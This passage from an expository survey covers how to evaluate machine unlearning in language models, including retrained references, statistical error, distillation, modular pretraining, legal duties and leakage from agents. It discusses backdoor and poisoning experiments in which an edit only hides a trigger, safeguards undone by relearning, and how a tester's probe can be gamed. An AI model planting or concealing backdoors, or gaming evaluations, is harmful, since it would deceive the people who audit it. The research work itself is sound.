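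Next, the tester checks that the original model beats the reference on the named skill. If it doesn't, the probe has nothing to detect. Pawelczyk and colleagues include the same check in their work on poisons. They train a model on poisoned data and measure the effect, and only then unlearn the poison and measure again. But a gap can have a trivial cause. If the solutions in F put each final answer in a box, and the marking program accepts only boxed answers, the original model may score higher because of its formatting, which is still an influence of training but isn't skill at algebra.

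The size of the gap also depends on how the tester trains the reference. In its arithmetic experiment, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* replaced the multiplication and division problems with extra English text, so the reference trained for as many steps as the original. In its Korean experiment, it added no replacement text, so the reference trained on half as much text. Leaving F out without replacing it is closer to the definition of retraining on R, but part of the gap may then come from the amount of training and not from what F contained. This hardly matters when F is 1 per cent of the data, but it could matter a lot when F is half of a short fine-tuning run.

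The tasks must share no prompts with F, and should also exclude rewordings of those prompts and copies with the numbers changed. The effect of F is clearest on problems that the original model solves and the reference doesn't, but keeping only those problems can bias the probe, because a single run of the reference fails some problems by bad luck. A second reference run would solve some of them, and the probe would falsely detect leftover influence in a model that never saw F. A tester who selects problems this way should use one pair of models to select them and run the probe on another.

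All three models then attempt the problems with the same instructions, settings and marking. Even an exact match between the unlearned model and the reference can't prove that the influence is gone. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) shows why by adding to a model's hidden layer everything the original model computed there, connected to the output with weights of zero. This can be done to any model, and the outputs don't change for any input, yet all the original's features are still inside. The construction is artificial, but *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports a similar case in which a model trained to imitate its reference matched the reference's outputs but still relearned the skill faster.

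The tester adds a recovery test and runs it on both the unlearned model and the reference model. In the mathematics case, the tester could train both models briefly on the same small set of solutions, then repeat the probe. Suppose the unlearned model's score rises from 49 to 60 per cent and the reference model's from 48 to 51. The gap has grown from 1 point to 9, and the new solutions alone can't explain that, because the reference model trained on them too. The speed of relearning depends on the size of the training steps, so *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tries several sizes and compares the fastest relearning found for each model.

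For poisoned data, the probe should measure the behaviour the attacker wanted. For the "Disney" backdoor, that is how often the model misjudges new reviews containing the word. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this kind of behaviour in an image classifier, ResNet-18. They poisoned 1 per cent of its training images by giving them a wrong label and adding a trigger (a small patch, a faint noise pattern or a slight warp). Without unlearning, the three triggers worked on 95, 100 and 77 per cent of test images. Editing a single layer, either the last or a middle one, cut these rates to 1.5, 7.8 and 5.5 per cent.

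Then they gave models with an edited last layer a single training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images, and the triggers again worked 97, 100 and 76 per cent of the time. After the same step, the triggers worked only 1 to 2 per cent of the time in a clean model, so the eight images can't have taught the trigger from scratch. This is strong evidence that the edit had only hidden the backdoor, though they tested no language models.

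### The leftover share

A simple ratio makes the comparison easier to read. It is an illustration, not an established metric:

leftover share = (unlearned − reference) / (original − reference)

A share of 1 means the unlearned model has kept all of the advantage the original gained from F, and 0 means it performs like the reference. A negative share means the unlearned model has also lost skill learned from R.

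Suppose a developer must make a model unlearn copied solutions to mathematics problems, and a tester writes 500 new problems. The forget questions ask for the next line of a copied solution. The reference model gets some of these right because many algebra steps are predictable. The figures are invented.

| Model | Forget questions | New problems | Leftover share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85% | 62% | 1 |
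| Retrained reference | 18% | 48% | 0 |
| Model A | 2% | 61% | 0.93 |
| Model B | 20% | 49% | 0.07 |
| Model C | 0% | 35% | −0.93 |

For model A, the share is (61 − 48) / (62 − 48) = 13/14, or 0.93. Model A has almost stopped reproducing the solutions but solves new problems nearly as well as before. Model C has the best forget score, but it has lost about as much of the skill from R as A has kept of the skill from F. Ranking the models by lowest forget score puts C first, A second and B last, although only B resembles a model trained without the solutions.

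### How large a difference counts

The models would get slightly different scores on another 500 problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions that someone could have asked. If a model gets a proportion p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error for model A is √(0.61 × 0.39 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points, and the reference's is also 2.2. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 3.1 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so A's excess of 13 points has an interval of roughly 7 to 19, which is clearly above zero. B's excess of 1 point has an interval of roughly −5 to 7.

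B's result is consistent with complete removal, but also with half of the influence remaining, since 7 points is half of the original gap. Reporting that B removed 93 per cent of the influence would therefore be a mistake.

Comparing the models problem by problem narrows the interval, because most models do badly on the same problems. In Miller's formula, the squared standard error of the difference falls by twice the product of the two standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for B drops from about 3.2 points to 2.2. Even then, the true excess must be at least 6.3 points, a leftover share of 0.45, for a probe with 500 problems to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Detecting an excess of 3 points with the same probability would take about 2,200 problems.

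Averaging each model's scores over several answers to every problem also reduces noise, up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, four answers per question halve the variance of a score, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against reducing noise by making the models answer less randomly, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

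These calculations assume that the problems are independent. If the tester made the 500 problems by varying 50 templates, a model that can't handle one template will fail all ten of its versions. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The same increase here would raise the standard error for A to over 9 points, and even an excess of 13 points would no longer be clearly above zero.

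Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, argue that standard formulas like these estimate uncertainty poorly on small tests. If an unlearned model misjudged none of the 58 "Disney" reviews, the formula would give a standard error of zero. But a backdoor that still worked 5 per cent of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing no errors in 58 reviews.

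### Why one training run is not enough

More problems can't remove the uncertainty that comes from training. Another training run with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights or the order of the data, gives a different model. Suppose the tester trains five references, and they score 44, 46, 48, 50 and 52 per cent. Their average is 48, as in the example. A tester who trained only one might have got either extreme:

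| Reference score | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 0.94 | 0.28 | −0.50 |
| 48% | 0.93 | 0.07 | −0.93 |
| 52% | 0.90 | −0.30 | −1.70 |

The result for A hardly changes, but B could seem to have kept over a quarter of the influence or to have lost too much. With several references, the tester can also check whether a model falls within their range. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used such a range to judge 14 ways of making a small image classifier forget the digit 3. Nearly all the methods brought accuracy on that digit down to 0.6 per cent or less, so the forget score couldn't separate them. They then measured how much the hidden layers revealed about the digit and compared the results with those of five retrained models. Gradient-based methods left more information than retraining did, and edits that removed whole directions from a layer left less. No approximate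 method fell within the retrained models' range on every measure.

The original model needs repeating too, since each unlearned model starts from one. Researchers often train one original model and run the unlearning method on it several times. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, explain why that isn't enough. If a tester trains I original models and runs the unlearning method J times on each, the variance of the average score is

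(1/I) × (training variance + unlearning variance / J)

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 4 points between training runs and 2 points between unlearning runs on the same original model. Averaging ten unlearning runs on one original model gives a standard deviation of √(16 + 4/10), or 4.05 points, and more unlearning runs can't reduce it below 4. Averaging over five original models with one unlearning run each reduces it to 2.

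Lanyon and colleagues measured both kinds of variation on image classifiers, using 75 training seeds and ten unlearning runs from each. A corrected version of selective synaptic dampening always gives the same result from the same starting model, so someone who repeated only the unlearning would see no variation. Across training seeds, its accuracy on the forgotten class had an average variance of 455, or a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. Some other methods hardly varied. The researchers also found the problem in language models.

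The same four researchers report even wider swings in *SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026). In one face-recognition test, the unlearned model's accuracy on F was on average 49 points below the reference's, with a standard deviation of 34 points across ten seeds. These swings probably overstate the risk for a larger probe, because the forget set had fewer than 20 images, making each worth more than 5 points, and every seed drew a different forget set.

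Repeating the training is practical when F is part of a short fine-tuning stage. Lanyon and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU in about ten minutes.

A small gap between the original and the reference makes the leftover share unstable. If the original scores 50 per cent and the reference 48, an unlearned model at 49 has a share of 0.5, and five more correct answers out of 500 would raise it to 1. In the earlier example, the same five answers would change the share by only 0.07. With 500 problems, the 2-point gap has an unpaired standard error of about 3 points, so its true value could be zero or negative. When the gap is this small, the tester should report the raw scores and leave out the share.

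### The same problems as a retain test

If a developer used the same 500 problems as a retain test, a higher score would be better, so A (61 per cent) would beat B (49) and C (35). Combined with the forget scores, this would make A look excellent, because it no longer reproduces the solutions and has lost almost no mathematical ability. But A fails the probe, where the target is the reference's 48 per cent.

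A drop in a skill after unlearning can be either damage or the intended loss of a derived capability. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, two sets of competition mathematics problems, fell significantly after unlearning with RMU or NPO, and it counts the drop as damage. That is probably correct, since the material to be forgotten was sensitive information that is unlikely to have taught the model any mathematics. A reference model trained without that material should score about as well as the original, so a probe would have the same target as the retain test. The targets differ only when the material to be forgotten contributed to the skill.

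Comparing every score with the reference avoids having to choose between them. In part of its evaluation, *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) uses a model fine-tuned only on the retain set as the target for predicting retained, forgotten and separate validation text, and describes methods as over- or under-unlearning relative to that model. In another comparison, it still treats lower accuracy on forgotten text as better.

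### How a probe can mislead

The most obvious danger is mistaking general damage for unlearning. Suppose an unlearning method leaves the skill from F intact but makes the model worse at everything, so that its score on the new problems falls from 62 to 49 per cent. The model's leftover share is then 0.07, the same as B's. To tell the two cases apart, the tester needs a control task that F shouldn't affect, such as geography questions, on which the original and the reference score the same. A model that also does worse on the control has probably suffered general damage.

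Text from R is a poor control because many unlearning methods train on R to preserve the model's performance on it. In *Forgetting-MarI*, one baseline method was used to make a model forget text about three Harry Potter characters, one after another. The model still predicted 78 per cent of the tokens in retained text correctly afterwards, but its perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text was about 61,550. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and this value is equivalent to choosing among 61,550 equally likely options. Another method gave a perplexity of 36 after two of the three unlearning requests.

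A damaged model can also retain information that the method was supposed to remove. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) applied gradient ascent to Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and raised its perplexity from 191 to about 10,200. A classifier trained on the model's internal state could still detect signs of memorised text with 93 per cent accuracy, the same as before. The model would have shown almost no ability on a test of any skill.

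When F made the original model worse, damage from unlearning raises the leftover share instead of lowering it. In the indiscriminate poisoning experiment of Pawelczyk and colleagues, gradient ascent reduced the most heavily poisoned classifier's accuracy from 69.6 per cent to 10.0, while the reference model scored 89.2. This gives a leftover share of 4 because the unlearning broke the model, not because the poison's influence quadrupled.

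A model may also learn from R the behaviour that the tester attributes to F. In the backdoor experiments, Bhattacharjee and colleagues assumed that the defender had found only a tenth of the poisoned images. If F contains only those, the other nine tenths are in R, and a model retrained on R still has the backdoor. In their tests, the triggers worked on 76 to 100 per cent of images after such retraining. By the retraining standard, a correctly unlearned model would keep the backdoor, so the edit that suppressed it removed too much. They instead compared the edited model with a clean one, which suits a defender who wants to remove the backdoor, but that goal differs from removing the influence of F.

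Tasks that resemble F too closely can hide a surviving skill. Suppose model A has learned to refuse anything that looks like one of the copied problems, and so refuses a fifth of the new ones. It still solves 61 per cent of the rest, but its overall score drops to about 49 per cent, which makes it look like B. Counting refusals separately or presenting the same mathematics in a different format would reveal this. Similar tasks can also cause the opposite error. If a new problem has the same answer as one in F, a model may give that answer from memory, and the probe will count residual knowledge as skill.

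Finally, a developer who knows the probe can aim for its target score. An unlearning method that gradually damages a model lowers its score from 62 per cent to 35, passing the target of about 48 on the way. If the developer stops there, the leftover share is zero, even though the method has removed no specific knowledge or capability. A second set of problems that the developer never sees would not catch this, because general damage lowers the score on those too.

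Comparing which problems each model solves can help distinguish correct unlearning from damage. Two models that each solve 48 per cent of the problems would agree on about half of them if their successes were unrelated. If two reference runs agree on 75 per cent, a correctly unlearned model should agree with a reference about as often. A model that reached 48 per cent through damage may well agree less, since damage need not cause failures on the same problems that a model fails when it has never seen the solutions.

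## What can stand in for a retrained model?

A derived-capability probe needs a retrained reference, which few people can afford for a large language model. Training compute grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Developers usually increase both together, so a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times the compute. Each deletion request also changes R, so it requires a new reference, or several because training runs differ. Yoon and colleagues add that a developer may no longer have the original training pipeline or detailed records of where the data came from. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* calls retraining computationally infeasible for modern language models and gives this as the reason evaluations rely on substitutes.

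A developer who could retrain after every deletion request wouldn't need unlearning, so a retrained model is mainly useful for testing an unlearning method before anyone relies on it. One expensive comparison may be enough for that test. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reduces the cost by fitting many experiments into a single pretraining run. One of those experiments removed 1,000 passages that a one-billion-parameter model had memorised.

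### An earlier checkpoint or a repeated stage

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The last checkpoint saved before training on F began has no trace of F, but it also lacks everything the model later learned from R. Suppose a model trained on copied mathematical solutions solves 62 per cent of new problems, and a model retrained without them would solve 48 per cent. The checkpoint might solve only 41 per cent, because it also missed some ordinary mathematics. Measured against the checkpoint, a perfectly unlearned model would seem to have kept a third of the skill gained from F, (48 − 41) / (62 − 41). If F was spread throughout pretraining, the only checkpoint without F is from near the start and hardly useful.

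If F was part of the fine-tuning data, a researcher can keep the same base model and repeat the fine-tuning on R alone, as TOFU and MUSE do. The researcher also needs to repeat any later training stages. This gives the right reference as long as the base model had never seen F's content. If it had, the reference also carries that earlier influence, and an unlearned model that keeps it will look correct.

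Results from this set-up may not apply when F came earlier in training. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on four datasets in sequence, varying whether the dataset to be unlearned came first, second, third or last. All four versions have the same retrained reference, since removing that dataset leaves the same three stages in the same order. Yet when gradient ascent was applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of the unlearned responses fell by 14.9 if their dataset had come first and by 2.9 if it had come last. The last position gave the least forgetting in 13 of 15 combinations of model and method. TOFU tests only this position, because unlearning starts right after the model has learned F.

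Yu and colleagues prove that, in linear regression, gradient ascent makes two models diverge exponentially if they were trained on the same data in different orders, so the two can't both end up near the same retrained model. They call matching a retrained model an "ill-posed target" for methods that use only F. That wording seems too strong, because the target is well defined. Their result shows that a method that ignores the training history can't reliably reach it. The result also doesn't cover the common methods that add training on R.

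### A smaller model, trained both ways

A model with a tenth of the weights costs about a hundredth as much to train, so a researcher may be able to train two, one with F and one without. Comparing them shows what F contributes at that size, but the contribution may differ in a larger model.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, measured this at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They trained ordinary models on all the data and filtered models on data without certain specialist topics, such as cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They then calculated the compute ratio, which is the share of its training that the ordinary model needed to predict a topic's text as well as the filtered model does. A ratio of 0.6 on cybersecurity means the filtered model predicts cybersecurity text as well as the ordinary one did after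 60 per cent of its training.

The ratio on removed topics fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while more of what large models learn is specific to the topic. If so, estimates from a small pair will understate what a large model learned from F. Testing pairs of several sizes would at least show the trend, though Roland and colleagues had only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

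### A model that never saw the material

A developer who wants to remove a topic, rather than a particular person's records, can filter it out before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) did this for text related to biological threats in *Deep Ignorance*, training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Another language model listed key terms from the 24,453 documents that WMDP supplies for unlearning biology, and the filter flagged any training document with at least two of them. The strong filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. In the weak version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage, and the filter removed only 4.96 per cent of that stage.

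The filtered models showed no loss on three general language tests or on MMLU without its biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text over 10,000 steps, and found that they substantially resisted relearning throughout. Earlier researchers had undone existing safeguards within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal state when a forbidden topic comes up. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

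The filtered models partly fill a gap in WMDP, which has no retrained reference. On multiple-choice questions, they scored higher than models with circuit breaking. Filtering is therefore worse if the goal is the lowest possible score, but the result also suggests that circuit breaking pushes accuracy below what a model would have if it had never read the material. On questions posed as text to complete, the filtered models scored at chance. They did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, because filtering had left their ability to read and use a passage intact.

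A model trained on filtered data is a good reference only if the filter is accurate. A keyword filter removes some harmless biology and misses dangerous text that uses other words. Roland and colleagues tested a more extreme case, in which half the training data had no topic labels and the filter kept all the unlabeled data. The filtered model's compute ratio on the topics it should have lacked was 0.85, so it had learned most of what the filter was supposed to keep out.

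### Distillation and removable modules

A developer can also get weights that never trained on F by distillation, which means training a fresh model to imitate an unlearned one. Starting from random weights is expensive, so *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* proposes a cheaper version called UNDO. It partly scrambles the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the damage by training the scrambled copy to imitate the unlearned model:

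starting weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + αβ · random noise

When α is zero, the copy's weights don't change, and when α and β are both one, it starts from random weights. In tests on small language and arithmetic models, those produced with the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as models retrained on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60 to 80 per cent of the compute that retraining did and needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

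The copy depends heavily on the model it imitates. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left that model with 62 per cent accuracy on the operations it should keep and 6.8 per cent on those it should forget. A method that makes the model's answers as uncertain as possible left it with 80 per cent and 1.3 per cent. Distillation gave less protection after RMU than after this other method. It also can't remove a skill that shows in the outputs. If a model refuses the copied mathematics problems but still solves new ones, a model trained to imitate it on new problems will learn to solve them too.

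GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), proposed by Roland and colleagues, is meant to keep F's influence in one place from the start of training. For each sensitive topic, it adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every layer. Virology text always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. After training, the developer can delete the virology module to get something close to a model trained without virology text, or keep it for trusted users.

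In a test on children's stories, GRAM's compute ratio was 0.95 on the topics it kept, against 0.96 for separately filtered models, and 0.61 against 0.65 on one removed topic. An 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp also closely matched five filtered models, with a fifth of their total training compute. After fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of a removed topic, GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering, while the same fine-tuning mostly reversed an ordinary unlearning method. When half the labels were missing, GRAM also removed topics better than filtering, with a ratio of 0.60 on those topics compared with 0.85.

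Deleting a module does not fully undo training on its topic. In the 800-million-parameter model, text on the sensitive topics updated the shared weights about half the time, so some of its influence must lie outside the modules. The developer also has to choose the topics before training, so the method doesn't help when a customer later asks for their records to be deleted. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary and says the company has not used GRAM in any production model. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not how well they perform tasks.

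### Retrained models that disagree

Even retraining doesn't produce a single correct set of answers. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* compares three models retrained without data on 20 TOFU authors, each with a different random seed. When asked about the profession of one forgotten author's father, the models gave "a professional videographer" probabilities of 0.2, 6 and about 30 per cent. The probabilities for "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" varied less, from 15 to 41 per cent.

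The study mainly criticizes scores that depend on a fixed reference answer, meaning a piece of text rather than a reference model. Gradient ascent on two TOFU authors raised the logarithm of forget quality from −20.73 to −5.03, a large improvement, when it was measured with the usual paraphrased answers. Yet the model still reproduced word for word an answer about one author's florist father and game-developer mother, and the score with the original wording was −31.05. These figures are puzzling, because the study says it uses base-10 logarithms, and 40 questions per model can't give a value below about −23. The reproduced answer is still good evidence of the problem.

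The proposed alternative, FADE, compares the answers that the two models actually give. The researchers sample 100 answers to each question from both the unlearned model U and the retrained reference V, then calculate

FADE = average over V's answers of log(P_V / P_U) + average over U's answers of log(P_U / P_V)

Here P_U and P_V are the probabilities that the two models assign to an answer. FADE is zero if the models behave identically and large if either often gives answers to which the other assigns a very low probability. The baseline is the distance between models retrained with different seeds.

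None of the five unlearning methods got close to this baseline on TOFU. NPO levelled off far from it, and gradient ascent moved further away as unlearning went on. In a parallel test on image generators, every method left the model further from the reference than it was before unlearning. Retrained models were 0.3 to 1.9 apart, while the original model was 84 to 108 from the reference and the unlearned models were 149 to 342 from it.

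That doesn't mean the original model had forgotten more. FADE heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to the reference model's outputs, so a model that produces gibberish or refuses to answer can score worse than one that still recalls the correct answer. A low FADE score doesn't prove removal either, since a model can match the reference's outputs and still relearn a forgotten skill faster than the reference does.

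### Facts that F shares with R

A retrained reference may also be able to reproduce content from F. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) took passages that a model could complete word for word, removed every training sequence that overlapped with them, and pretrained new models (350 million to 2.8 billion parameters) on the rest. The new models still completed some of the passages exactly, either because shorter fragments of those passages remained in the data or because the text was easy to predict.

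F and R share facts more often than exact wording. If a newspaper asks a developer to delete its report of an earthquake, R may still contain an encyclopedia article about the same earthquake. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this case. The researchers used GPT-4 to invent 120 professors and wrote about them in five documents, each in a different style, such as an interview or a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document has another 12 of its own. One document is F and the other four are R. A correct method should remove the 12 professors found only in F and keep the 60 that F shares with R.

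They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all five documents and trained a reference on the four in R. They then tested nine unlearning methods. The scores are for word overlap with the true answers, out of 100:

| Model | Facts only in F | Shared facts | Facts only in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Retrained reference | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
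| Gradient ascent, with training on R | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| Gradient ascent, staying close to the original on R | 24.9 | 56.2 | 57.4 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| NPO, with training on R | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 |
| NPO, staying close to the original on R | 30.4 | 52.7 | 52.8 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 |
| Gradient ascent on memorised text, then task vector | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 |

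None of the nine methods came near the reference. All of them kept far more of F's own facts than they should have and lost at least a quarter of the shared ones. The scores in the last column are low partly because Jeung and colleagues stopped each method at the first epoch where this score fell below 70. The stopping rule doesn't explain why most methods damaged shared facts more than facts found only in R. The methods probably make F's sentences less likely without distinguishing facts that only F supplied from facts that four other documents also support. Giving more weight to R in gradient ascent protected the shared facts up to a point, but also preserved more of what the model should have forgotten.

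A score that rewards forgetting everything in F would count the loss of facts that F shares with R as success. Before using such a score, a tester should check which of F's questions the reference can answer, or at least search R for the facts in F.

### What should remain after forgetting

Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, argue that unlearning methods usually aim for the wrong result. Methods train a model to refuse, to spread its probability evenly, or to avoid certain answers. Cong and colleagues say that what should remain is the prediction of a model trained on R alone, with the probability it would give to every possible answer. Their goal is the usual retraining standard, but they apply it to each answer separately. For a question q and an answer y, the correction is

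Δ(y, q) = log P(y | q) under the original model − log P(y | q) under the retrained reference

Suppose the original model gives "Lisbon" a probability of 93 per cent, and the reference gives it 20 per cent as a guess from the author's name. The correction is then log(0.93/0.20), or about 1.54. If R also mentions her birthplace, the two probabilities might be 95 and 90 per cent, so the correction would be only 0.05 and the answer should barely change.

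They also prove that suppression limits how closely an unlearned model can match the reference. If the reference gives a set of answers a total probability of ρ, and a method lowers that total to α or less, the unlearned model must differ from the reference by at least ρ − α. For example, if the reference gives "Lisbon" a probability of 20 per cent and the method holds it to 1 per cent, the unlearned model is off by at least 19 percentage points. Suppressing fewer answers avoids this error but leaves the model able to produce paraphrases of the forgotten fact.

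Nobody can calculate the correction without the reference, so their method, EASE, estimates it with two small assistant models. One is trained on F and the parts of R most similar to it, and the other only on those parts of R. EASE subtracts the first assistant's scores from the original model's logits and adds the second's. On a TOFU task with ten forgotten authors, EASE's distribution of truth ratios diverged from the reference's by 0.016, compared with 0.050 and 0.268 for two other methods, though the confidence intervals for 0.016 and 0.050 overlap.

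Cong and colleagues use the scoring they criticise in part of their own evaluation. They wrote 232 questions that each ask about a forgotten author and a retained one, and measured how much the responses overlapped with the forgotten answer. The reference scored 0.282, EASE 0.245, and ULD, an earlier method that also adjusts logits, 0.315. They count EASE's lower score as 22 per cent less leakage than ULD's, but ULD's score is slightly closer to the reference's.

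EASE applies its correction while the model is answering and leaves the original weights unchanged. The deployed system still contains everything the original model learned from F, and it also includes an assistant trained on F.

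## When is it enough that the model does not answer?

If the harm comes entirely from users reading a text, a system that reliably withholds the text prevents the harm. If a chatbot gives out a woman's phone number, for example, she may not care what stays in the weights as long as nobody can get the number out. A publisher may feel the same way about copied pages, and a company may only want its assistant to stop explaining how to make a toxin.

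Retraining without her data could serve her worse than a filter would. The retrained reference model may still output her number if the number also appears in the retain set R, or it may make up a number that belongs to someone else. A filter can block her number wherever the model got it.

Bogen and colleagues describe a more serious case. A developer retrains a model without one woman's records, which removes everything the developer was supposed to remove. But when a user gives the model the woman's address and age, it infers her state of health from what it learned about similar people. Even a wrong guess may violate her privacy, so a refusal is better than any answer, true or false.

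The same problem arises with copyright. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, but it can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures include people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. A film studio that wants to prevent such drawings needs control over the model's outputs.

Even if a model never trained on some dangerous material, a user can paste it into the prompt and the model can still reason about it. Removing knowledge from the model can't prevent this, but a prompt filter might catch it. Bogen and colleagues suspect that the interested parties often care about suppression rather than removal.

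### How much the critics concede

Yoon and colleagues, who want to reserve the word "unlearning" for removing training influence, grant much of this. They call non-disclosure valuable, and often sufficient when the goal is only to control outputs. They also agree that a retrained model may invent answers, or give correct ones learned from other data. They don't see this as an objection to the retraining standard, because removing the influence of the forget set F was never meant to make a model truthful or silent. A developer who wants the model to abstain even when R contains the answer is setting a policy. Yoon and colleagues don't say whether removing influence or controlling outputs is the better goal.

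There are two main objections to treating a model's failure to answer as enough. First, tests usually cover a fixed family of prompts, so the model may still answer in a recovery test. Second, stopping the model from answering does not remove derived capabilities, such as the skill it gains from copied mathematical solutions.

A defender of non-disclosure can answer the objection about prompts, at least in principle, but has no similar answer to the objection about skills. The defence requires the model to withhold information reliably, so a model that reveals it when a prompt is reworded fails by that standard and needs better filters and wider tests.

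Yoon and colleagues also consider keeping "unlearning" as an umbrella term and adding qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". They find this compromise reasonable if each qualifier also determines what counts as evidence. Researchers claiming data unlearning would have to compare the model with a retrained reference or a stated proxy, and those claiming behaviour unlearning would have to test the behaviour they set out to control. Otherwise a paper could still cite the right to erasure as its motivation and then report a ROUGE score near zero as success. The compromise seems to give up very little, since what researchers compare the model with matters more than what they call the method.

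### What the law asks for

Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argue that removal and suppression satisfy different legal duties. If a statute requires a company to remove data from a model's training set, a method that only makes certain outputs less likely would probably not comply. Hiding the data may also fail to address a complaint that the company never had consent to use it. In that case, it may still be acceptable for the model to make inferences about the person, as long as they rest on data that the company processed with proper consent.

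Suppression also has a precedent. In 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on requests to remove links from Google's search results. Google had to hide the links from people in EU countries who searched for the person's name, but didn't necessarily have to delete the underlying data. Its measures had to "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" access, which is a non-disclosure standard that tolerates some failures.

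A filter can conflict with a duty to delete, because the operator may have to keep the phone number to recognise and block it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) works to keep the application of EU data protection law (the GDPR) consistent between countries. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), national authorities decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. A model qualifies only if it is very unlikely that anyone will extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain such data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

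A filter helps with queries, but the company has the weights, so a filter alone would probably not make a model anonymous. Recovery tests are closer to what the opinion requires, and the opinion lists resistance to state-of-the-art attacks among the things a company can document. Neither condition concerns skills. The EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to running an unlawfully trained model if the company has since anonymised it and can show that running it involves no personal data. Those rules would therefore let the company keep a skill that its model gained from data it had no right to use.

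The company could still face penalties for the training itself. According to *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS, authorities may impose fines or temporary limits, or order the company to retrain the model or erase some or all of the dataset. People can also request erasure of personal data that a company processed unlawfully, as Velli (2024) notes in a commentary on the opinion.

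Regulators may go further and seek deletion of the entire model, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. Deletion removes both the facts and the skills, along with everything the model learned from data that nobody objected to. Bogen and colleagues see the appeal of unlearning as a more precise alternative. Deadlines also make unlearning look attractive. California gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90, and a company can hardly retrain a large model for every request. It could instead collect requests, remove the data at the next scheduled training run, and use a filter until then.

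In a copyright case, a retrained model is not conclusive evidence of whether an artist's work caused the disputed picture. If a model trained without the work still produces the picture, the company could argue that the work wasn't the cause. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, because other copies or derivative works may remain in the training data. A failure to produce the picture wouldn't be conclusive either, since two training runs on the same data can produce quite different outputs.

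They expect courts and regulators to accept reasonable best efforts. A company might have to both remove specific data from the model and suppress related outputs, but not face a huge fine if the model still produces something similar.

### Silence in every channel

Most unlearning tests check only the model's final answer. But many companies now deploy language models as agents, which write out their reasoning, call tools such as a database search, and read the results before they answer. A secret missing from the answer may still appear in the reasoning, the tool calls, or the results.

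In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by inventing 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, an address, an occupation and an employer, and choosing 1,000 of them to be forgotten. In each experiment, they put the secrets in one of four places: the model's weights, its prompt, a searchable collection of texts, or a database. They then asked the agent for one fact at a time and checked six channels: its reasoning, tool calls, tool results, retrieved passages, final answer, and a summary they requested afterwards. A query counted as a leak if the secret appeared in any of them.

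Without any unlearning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 leaked as follows:

| Where the secret is | Queries that leak in the final answer | Queries that leak in any channel |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 15.2% | 68.2% |
| Prompt | 19.2% | 22.3% |
| Text collection | 20.3% | 60.2% |
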